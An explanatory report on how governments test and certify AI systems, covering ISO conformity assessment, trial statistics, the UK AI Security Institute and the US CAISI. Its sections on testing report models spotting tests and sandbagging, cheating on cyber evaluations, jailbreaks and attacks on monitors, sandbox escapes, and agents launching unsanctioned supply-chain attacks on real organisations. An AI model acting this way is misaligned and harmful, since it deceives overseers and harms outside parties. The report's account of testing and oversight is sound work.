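# How governments build public capacity to test and certify AI systems

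## What testing and certifying an AI system involves

Governments buy and regulate AI systems, and for both jobs they need to know whether a system does what its supplier claims. Testing an AI system means running it on chosen tasks by a written procedure and recording what it does. Certifying one means that an independent body states in writing that the system, or the organisation behind it, meets certain requirements. Laboratories and certifiers have long done both for kettles, lifts and medical devices, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. These practices are hard to apply to products built on large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and will produce an answer to almost any request.

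### The vocabulary

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, with a stated method and a score. Evaluators often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, to compare systems. A standard is a published document that sets requirements or test methods so that different testers can check the same thing. Many of the relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so their names begin with "ISO/IEC".

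ISO/IEC 17000, which defines the field's terms, describes conformity assessment as a demonstration that "specified requirements are fulfilled" (ISO, 2020). Testing, inspection, auditing and certification are all kinds of conformity assessment, so each depends on someone first stating the requirements. A requirement may be as general as "treats customers fairly", but a laboratory can't test for it until someone turns it into something measurable.

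The type of assessment depends on who carries it out. A first-party assessment is done by the maker, or by an outside consultant who works for the maker and under its control. A second-party assessment is done by a body with an interest in using the product. ISO's examples are purchasers, including central government procurement bodies, and regulators who protect consumers. A third party must be independent of the supplier and have no interest in using the product. By this definition, a ministry that tests a system it means to use is a second party.

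Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. If the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial enough to do its work.

### One chatbot and the chain above it

Suppose a small software company builds a chatbot for an electric utility to answer customers' questions about their bills. The company rents the language model from a large AI developer and adds its own instructions and the utility's price lists. One requirement is that the chatbot must not quote a wrong tariff.

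The company tests the chatbot first. It writes a few hundred questions, reads the answers, fixes what it can and declares that the product meets the requirement. The company has the best access to the chatbot, but it also has the most reason to stop looking for problems once the answers seem good enough.

The utility may want more than a declaration, so the company sends the chatbot to a testing laboratory. ISO/IEC 17025 (ISO, 2017) sets out what makes a laboratory trustworthy: competent staff, suitable facilities and equipment (including software and reference data), validated methods and an evaluation of measurement uncertainty. The laboratory also needs a decision rule for how to account for that uncertainty when it reports a pass or a fail. If the requirement is 96% correct answers and the chatbot scores 97%, give or take two points, the rule determines whether it passes. The laboratory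 must keep what it learns confidential unless the customer publishes the results or agrees to their release, or the law requires disclosure.

A certifier then reviews the laboratory's results and decides whether to issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2012), which governs certifiers of products, processes and services, bars them from designing, making, installing, distributing or maintaining the products they certify, and from selling advice to their clients. Each certificate's scope identifies the product, the certification scheme and the standard, including its publication date. The client pays the certifier's fees, which creates a conflict of interest that ISO/IEC 17065 manages but does not end. It requires certifiers to identify risks to their impartiality and show how they remove or reduce those risks.

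If the chatbot later starts quoting wrong tariffs, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the company must then stop advertising the certificate. The certifier cannot take the chatbot off the market, and the certificate alone does not give the utility any legal guarantee.

Accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), check the certifiers. They also evaluate one another under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011, so that one country can accept certificates from another. Two international associations used to run this mutual recognition, one for laboratories and one mainly for certifiers. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from both, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Existing accreditations carry over. ISO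 writes standards but does not certify anyone, as its *Conformity assessment* page explains.

The state sits above the accreditation body in this chain, though sometimes nobody does. An accreditation body's authority can come from government, but ISO notes that it can also come from contracts or market acceptance. A state can make certification compulsory by requiring a certificate before a product is sold. The European Union does this for some products, and its member states designate the certifiers, which are called notified bodies. Without such a law, the chatbot company can stop at its own declaration, and the only pressure to do more comes from customers.

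### Certifying the product or certifying the company

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation governs its work with AI. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A company that advertises an "ISO-certified" AI product may therefore have no certificate for the product itself. An auditor would ask the chatbot company whether it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects its mistakes, but would not have to establish how often the chatbot quotes a wrong tariff.

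Accredited certifiers already offer this kind of certification. BSI, the British standards company, was the first certifier to hold UKAS accreditation for the standard, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001* page. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) later set rules for such certifiers and requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. To put a mark on the chatbot itself, the company would need a product scheme under ISO/IEC 17065. The certifier in that scheme may reuse the management-system certificate to avoid repeating checks.

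A management certificate is weak evidence of how an AI system behaves, so a public buyer who accepts one in place of a product test learns little about the product. The certificate still has some value, because a company with no procedure for handling complaints will probably handle them badly, and procedures outlast any one version of a product.

### Where AI strains the chain

A kettle has one use, and a laboratory can test for it. ISO/IEC 17025 defines validation in terms of requirements that are adequate "for an intended use". The electricity chatbot also has an intended use, but customers can type anything into it, including questions about their medication. The rented model underneath has no list of intended uses. A certifier can limit the certificate to billing questions, or claim to cover the model in general while testing only a small part of what it does.

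A product may change after it is certified. ISO/IEC 17065 requires a client to tell its certifier "without delay" about changes that may affect conformity, such as modifications to the product. That works for a factory that alters a design every few years, but the chatbot company may rewrite its instructions every week, and the AI developer may replace the rented model on its own schedule. A certifier that reassessed the product after every change would never finish, but without any reassessment the certificate would soon be out of date. ISO confirmed the 2012 text of the standard in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

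The cycle is about six months for the large developers, according to Jake Taylor, a physicist who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) compares current practice to a chip factory that tests only finished wafers, which reveals that a wafer failed but not which step caused the failure. Chip makers solved this by measuring at every step. Taylor wants evaluators to do the same from inside the AI companies, which would give them timely results but make it harder for them to stay independent.

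Test results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. Language models process text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and an evaluator limits how many a model may use. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions* (2026) reports a test in which 11 models received the same prompt twice, first with a limit of 1,500 tokens and then with a limit of 8,000. Eight of the models ran out of tokens under the lower limit and returned unusable output, but all 11 returned valid output under the higher one. An evaluator who had used only the lower limit might have wrongly concluded that eight of the models were incapable of the task.

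Giving a model more computing to work with raises its test scores more on hard tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, studied this effect across seven benchmarks and up to 12 models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It raised token limits to between ten and a thousand times the usual level and let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it allowed 5 million tokens per question, compared with a typical published limit of 64,000. Scores on that exam and in mathematics and cybersecurity kept rising well past the usual limit, though some other benchmarks gained much less. Newer models generally reached higher scores at high token limits, so a test with a fixed low limit may understate progress more with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues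 conclude that evaluators should report a curve showing how capability changes with the amount of computing used.

How much the token limit matters depends on the purpose of the test. The electricity company decides how many tokens its chatbot may use, so the laboratory can test at that limit. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power grid can't rely on a fixed limit, because a well-funded attacker will use as many tokens as the attack needs.

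The last difficulty, which does not arise with products such as kettles, is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. If so, it can behave well just for the test, or deliberately underperform to hide an ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research programme LASR Labs with two AISI co-authors, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed 12 models 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families in the study.

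Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked directly, not whether they raise the question unprompted or act on the answer. The results also depended on the question used, since one that drew out the ability in one model could do little better than chance with another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, distinguishes recognising a test from behaving differently because of it, and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead when they do not specify which was measured. Even so, testers can no longer assume that a model behaves in the laboratory as it will in use.

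### How many clean trials are enough

If the laboratory puts 300 billing questions to the chatbot and finds no wrong tariff, the failure rate may still be above zero. A chatbot that fails in one of every 200 conversations on average would get through 300 without a failure more than a fifth of the time.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%; any higher rate would make the clean run even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

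After 300 trials without a failure, the laboratory can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100, but it cannot rule out lower rates. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the laboratory would need about 4,700 trials to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Even that rate is not especially strict, because a chatbot with 10,000 conversations a day would still give ten customers a wrong tariff daily.

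Surgeons faced this problem before AI testers did. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to explain the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They described it as valid for series of more than 30 cases.

The rule requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. AI systems easily break both conditions. Three thousand rewordings of one question amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. An update to the chatbot may change the probability of failure, and the laboratory must then restart its count. The bound also holds only for conditions like those of the test. A laboratory that wrote polite questions in good English has learned little about how the chatbot responds to angry customers or people trying to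 trick it. If the model can detect that it is being tested, the bound may not apply to real customers at all. The same arithmetic applies to police use of facial recognition, where the failure being counted is a false match for someone who is not on the watchlist.

### What a public tester needs

A public body that wants to do this work, or to check that others do it properly, needs five things.

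- Staff who can design a test and judge its result. For auditors of AI management systems, ISO asks for four years' work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. That may do for checking procedures. It is thin preparation for probing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.
- Access to the system, in the version that people will use and early enough to matter. For frontier models that usually means pre-deployment testing, before the developer releases the model. ISO/IEC 42006 tells a certifier to refuse the audit if the client withholds information that the audit cannot do without. A public tester that depends on a company's goodwill has no stronger remedy.
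- Tools, meaning test sets, software and computing. At 5 million to 30 million tokens for a single attempt at a single task, the limits that McFadyen and colleagues set in their main experiment, computing is a serious item in the budget.
- Standards, so that two testers who examine the same system can reach the same answer and a supplier knows in advance what it has to meet.
- Power to act on a bad result, by delaying a release, refusing a purchase, imposing a fine or ordering a product off the market.

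Testing teams rarely have skilled staff, funding and access at the same time. Taylor writes that the first US team was small and excellent but had "neither the funding nor the access" to work alongside the leading companies.

A government can take on almost any role in testing and certification. ISO's rules allow a laboratory or a certifier to be a government body, and a government authority can own a certification scheme and write its rules. Britain employs testers inside a government department. The United States gave the task to its measurement institute, which has traditionally worked on methods and standards. Singapore publishes testing tools and relies on accredited private testers. The European Union writes certification into law, and China requires testing before a service reaches the public. Some police organisations have their own testing bodies, which puts the tester close to the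 system's user. Several governments also test models jointly.

A government can set testing requirements for the AI systems it buys without creating a new regulator. Taylor calls purchasing the fastest tool the US government has, since agencies could refuse any system that comes without evidence of what the supplier checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. The precedent is a federal validation programme for cryptography, which dates from 1995 and created a market for trustworthy modules. However, purchasing requirements cover only the systems the government buys, and others can also cause harm.

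A government can also leave the testing to industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body funded by the leading AI companies and modeled on the US securities industry's self-regulator. It would test models that companies volunteer up to thirty days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measuring inside the institutions being measured. The objection is sound, but the proposal has some appeal for governments short of money and engineers, because the companies have both, and complete access to their own models.

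## The United Kingdom: a testing laboratory inside government

Britain hired AI testers before it had any law for them to enforce. They work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside central government. Its staff examine the most capable AI models, often before the developers release them, and report their findings to ministers and the companies. AISI has had skilled staff, public money and early access to models together, which few testing teams have managed, but it has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

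### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes the institute as the world's first state-sponsored organisation to focus on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest.

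The AI Security Institute grew quickly. In February 2024 it reported that it had taken on 23 new researchers since October and had begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies it deals with.

The Labour government renamed the institute in February 2025. As the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told members that the institute's work dealt with serious security risks, such as the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and promised that the institute would test models from any country, "open or closed".

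The new name changed the work less than one might expect. Kyle presented it as a better label for what the team had always done, and AISI still publishes research that has little to do with weapons or hacking. In September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. In 2026 it released a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, and a paper on how the phrasing of a question affects how much a model flatters the user.

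In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce* reports. Under the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, responsibility for AISI passes to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specifies the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November AISI's website still listed the old department as its parent.

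AISI's new home puts it nearer to the prime minister, which helps a body that can only advise. The same office contains the AI Taskforce, whose job includes spreading AI through the public sector. AISI's parent is therefore likely to use the systems AISI tests, which would make it a second party in ISO's terms. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung, previously AISI's chief technology officer, became both its vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser. This does not show that anyone has softened a result, but a finding against a model that ministries want to buy would now go to the people who want to buy it.

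### Money, people and computers

Before the reorganisation, the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to policy, operations and strategy teams. It also had priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion.

In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That equals almost two years of funding at the earlier rate, though how much it adds each year depends on how long it has to last.

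Taxpayers fund AISI, so it avoids the conflict of interest of a certifier paid by the companies it certifies. The government as a whole is less independent of AI developers. The same Treasury package includes a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose models AISI tests.

In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at between about £65,000 and £145,000 a year, made up of a standard civil service salary plus an allowance for technical skills. That is generous by government standards but modest compared with what the leading AI companies pay. AISI has still recruited from those companies. Leung came from OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

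People also move from government to AI companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), described this as "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford's post was not at AISI, but a public tester has to recruit from the same small group of people who understand frontier models.

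### How AISI tests a model

AISI works under voluntary agreements, so it needs a company's consent to test a model before release. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere among the developers that have committed to work with AISI. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models.

The version of a model that the company provides affects what testers can learn. A model on public sale refuses many dangerous requests, so testers need a version with its safeguards off to find out what it could do, and one with them on to find out how well the safeguards work.

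The testers then choose which risks to examine. Some of AISI's research areas cover how people might misuse a model, such as to attack computer networks or manipulate voters. Others cover how a model might act against its operators' wishes, such as by copying itself, evading control or sabotaging safety research.

To test a model's knowledge quickly, AISI can put hundreds of questions to it and score the answers automatically. But a model that can explain an attack may not be able to carry it out, so the testers also set practical tasks. They turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it run commands and use tools, and they place it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable system. These challenges are easy to score because the agent either finds the text or doesn't.

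A cyber range is harder than separate challenges. It is a simulated network of many machines, and an attacker has to break into one, find passwords or weaknesses there, use them to reach the next, and continue until it controls the target. An agent that succeeds at each of 20 steps 90% of the time and cannot retry would complete all of them about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). An agent can therefore score well on separate challenges and poorly on a range, and a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often it completes the attack. Early in 2026, AISI ran seven models on two ranges it had designed.

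AISI tests safeguards differently, using expert red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Beaumont reports that work on biological risks with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Another of its teams attacks the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally to catch misbehaving models.

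Test scores still need checking, because an agent may reach the goal by a route the test's designers never intended, and the score then measures something other than the skill in question. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score can also be too low because a model underperformed on purpose, and AISI has compared ten methods for detecting this. Its staff study transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, and the institute has built software to help because long runs produce so much text.

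AISI gives its results first to the developers and officials who can use them. A developer that learns of a jailbreak before release can fix it. AISI describes its access to models as a way to support companies' decisions about safety, and the company still decides whether to release the model. Inside government, AISI briefs policymakers and runs exercises with national security agencies.

### Inspect, the software AISI gives away

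AISI writes much of its own testing software, and in April 2024 it released the main piece, Inspect, as open source. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the tasks and any correct answers. The solver sets out how the model works on each task, such as in one reply, over several turns of conversation or with tools. The scorer marks the outcome by comparing it with the correct answer or by having another model grade it.

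The division lets a tester change one part and know that the others have stayed the same. For example, the tester can run the same tasks on a newer model, or on the same model with a higher token limit. Grading by another model adds a source of error, and in 2025 AISI published a statistical method for measuring how reliable such graders are.

In November 2024 AISI published dozens of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, and in 2025 it added a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes and ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping untrustworthy models under control. In June 2026 it made public parts of the engineering behind its own evaluations. Beaumont writes that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, and calls them the most widely used government-backed tools. As AISI's director, Beaumont is not a neutral judge, and few governments have produced anything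 comparable.

Even so, releasing Inspect helped other testers in a way that AISI's own testing could not. A university or a small government team can start from working software instead of spending its first year writing it, and teams that use Inspect can exchange files and see exactly how each ran a test. But Inspect is not a standard. It does not specify which tasks to use, how many tokens to allow or what score is acceptable, so two laboratories could use it properly and reach different conclusions about the same model.

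AISI does not release some of its tests, because publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would give some of that knowledge away, and developers could train their models on the questions. Outsiders therefore have to take the results of those tests on trust.

### The hardest network falls

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network. AISI had hardened it and planted no way in, so an attacker had to find real weaknesses. The two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks cost a median of $168.

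The conditions favoured the models. AISI had the safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the models can do, but an ordinary customer would first have to get past their refusals. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might have staff who notice and block an intruder. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. This is the most awkward condition because it leaves open how the models would have done from the intended starting point.

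However, a hundred attempts at about $168 each would cost under $17,000, so an attacker with modest funds could afford to fail many times. Defenders and safeguards would have to stop nearly all of those attempts.

Models have improved quickly on these tests. Only in April did Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview become the first model to beat the small, weakly defended network built by the AI Security Institute (AISI). Soon afterwards, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations from end to end. By December, the hardest range had also been beaten. A test that the best models always pass cannot show which of them is better or how much the next one has improved, so AISI has to keep building harder networks as fast as companies train models.

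The test also shows how a public laboratory can independently check a company's account of its own product. OpenAI had given both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework, and AISI concluded that its test result supported the rating. If AISI had found the rating too low, it could have said so, but it could not have made OpenAI change it.

### Paying for a fair measurement

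AISI's study of token limits, by McFadyen and colleagues, implies that AISI has to spend more to measure AI systems fairly. AISI had already found the same effect in cybersecurity, working with the security company Irregular.

A chart of AI capability over time may partly reflect the tester's budget, which matters for a minister reading it. But without a limit on spending per task, one difficult task could use up the money meant for a hundred others.

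AISI's free software, optstop, saves money on repeated trials. It keeps running tests where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Testers can't use it to find out how much a determined attacker would be willing to spend.

### When the agents acted outside the test

Testing an agent that can break into networks is itself risky. In the third quarter of 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. A follow-up in October examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software or services the target depends on.

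AISI already had reason to worry about its sandboxes. In March 2026 it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In April it placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform to see what the agent could learn. Despite the precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July AISI published an account of an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search the same platform for configuration mistakes.

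After the incident, AISI tested for the behaviour directly. In simulations it reported on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Problems of this kind are therefore not limited to one developer. On 1 October, AISI described the security changes it had made to its testing environment and the work that remained.

Such repairs have limits. An agent with no connection to the outside world can do little harm, but some attacks only make sense on a network that resembles the real internet, and an escape would matter more as the resemblance grew. Companies have the same difficulty. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

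AISI deserves credit for publishing an account of its own failure when Britain has no mandatory incident reporting, a gap that the Commons committee overseeing business and technology lists among the faults of the country's AI safety framework. But AISI also wrote the investigation into that failure. It asks companies to accept outside scrutiny, so it has good reason to accept some itself.

### What AISI cannot do

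AISI has no legal right to see a model, and this has caused trouble more than once. In 2024 Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the Commons science committee were concerned by claims that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed at Bletchley Park to provide them. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, which had worked closely with AISI, had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons.

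AISI needs nobody's permission to test open-weight models, because their developers publish them for anyone to download. In mid-2026 it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The government can use such results to estimate how long it has before abilities that companies now restrict become available to everyone. But the results come too late to affect the models tested, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

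AISI also cannot stop a developer from releasing a model, even if its testers think the model is dangerous. It can warn the company, tell ministers or publish its findings, but these steps work only if someone else chooses to act. Publishing is also the step most likely to make a company less willing to share its next model.

That may be one reason so much of the work stays private. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but its blog summaries had named only five of them by then. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests to describe the field as a whole. There are good reasons to withhold results, including commercial confidentiality and the danger of publishing instructions for an attack. But general trends are of little help to a public buyer who wants to know about a particular model.

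Parliament has also found AISI hard to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September 2026 that AISI had taken until that week to confirm a meeting requested in July, and had then offered a date when members would be away. The institute did appear at a hearing on 13 October. MPs also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind that day about how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

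### Parliament asks for legal powers

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and it repeated the promise in similar terms in that year's King's Speech. According to Rough, no bill containing such rules has followed. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power by mid-October.

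*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the strongest parliamentary case for going further. The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" and credits it to voluntary cooperation and the institute's ability to attract talent. But it says cooperation is not enough because it does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

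The committee identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. One gap is the lack of statutory powers to access models. The committee wants this fixed so that access to unreleased models no longer depends on developers' goodwill. Another is that no independent body has to confirm a company's claims about its model's safety. AISI's tests sometimes do this, as with OpenAI's cyber rating, but only for the models and questions that the company and the institute have agreed on. Other gaps include the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment and weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

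A legal right of access would stop companies from choosing when to cooperate, but it might also reduce the help they give AISI voluntarily. Companies now provide help that would be hard to specify in a statute, such as their engineers' time and an early view of how they develop their models. Under compulsion, they may hand over only what the law requires. That risk seems worth taking, because a company can withdraw voluntary cooperation before its most worrying release, when the government needs it most. Whether AISI or a regulator should hold the power is a separate question.

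A harder obstacle is that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, which the committee notes are outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a developer might respond by releasing it there late or not at all, and the model would still exist. This is partly why the committee proposes an international convention on AI safety alongside domestic law and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

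Departments normally reply to a select committee within two months, which would put the government's answer in January 2027. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), was noncommittal when the committee asked about regulation in September, replying that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November, and No 10 published their four-page letter the next day (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that day that AISI believed current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. This limits the reassurance that AISI's own tests can offer,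 because a good result for a current model doesn't show that the same safety methods will work for the next generation.

Burnham responded on the day the letter came out, telling a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree on one principle, that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement that includes independent checks on AI. In December the magazine Business Quarter reported, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British bill. For now, AISI still has to ask developers for access to their models.

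## The United States: a measurement institute and classified testing

The United States also depends on AI companies to hand over their models voluntarily, but it splits the testing between two agencies. A small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement institute, runs unclassified tests and writes guidance for other testers. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, has been responsible for deciding, using a classified test, which models are so capable at hacking that the government should see them early.

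### Why a measurement institute

A national measurement institute maintains the references that other people's measurements depend on. NIST calibrates instruments, accredits laboratories and sells reference materials, such as steel whose composition it has established. A laboratory analyses the steel on its own equipment, and if its result differs from NIST's, it knows the equipment needs checking.

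AI testers have few references like that. Two testers can give one model the same benchmark and get different scores because one allowed more tokens or supplied better tools. NIST was a sensible place to work on the problem because it specializes in getting laboratories' measurements to agree and had spent years testing face recognition software. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST linked its first agreements with AI companies to more than 120 years of measurement science.

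NIST does not regulate anyone, which probably made developers more willing to show it unreleased models. But it also cannot make a developer fix the problems its tests find. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with federal road safety officials, who crash cars, share the results with the public and set national standards.

### One centre, three names

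The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It also formed TRAINS, a taskforce on national security testing. According to NIST, the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

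In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit them.

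The centre's remit did change, though, and it now focuses on what its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of adversaries, looks for back doors in foreign systems and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added more tasks. Those listed in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) include evaluating Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guide to managing AI risks. A measurement institute is useful because people on all sides trust its numbers. Political instructions about what to measure put that trust at risk,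 even though a buyer may well want to know whether a chatbot censors its answers.

In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's directives, according to Politico reporting cited in Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*.

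On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). By mid-October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "SI" in its recent documents therefore means AI of any kind, including ordinary software.

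Presidents and their commerce secretaries created the institute and later converted it into CAISI without a vote in Congress. Their successors could redirect it in the same way.

### Checking a supplier's claim

A public tester can independently check a company's claims, as the centre did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published results that put its new open-weight model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old. The centre tested the model itself in April 2026 and concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It published the results on 1 May in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

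The centre used nine benchmarks in five fields. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

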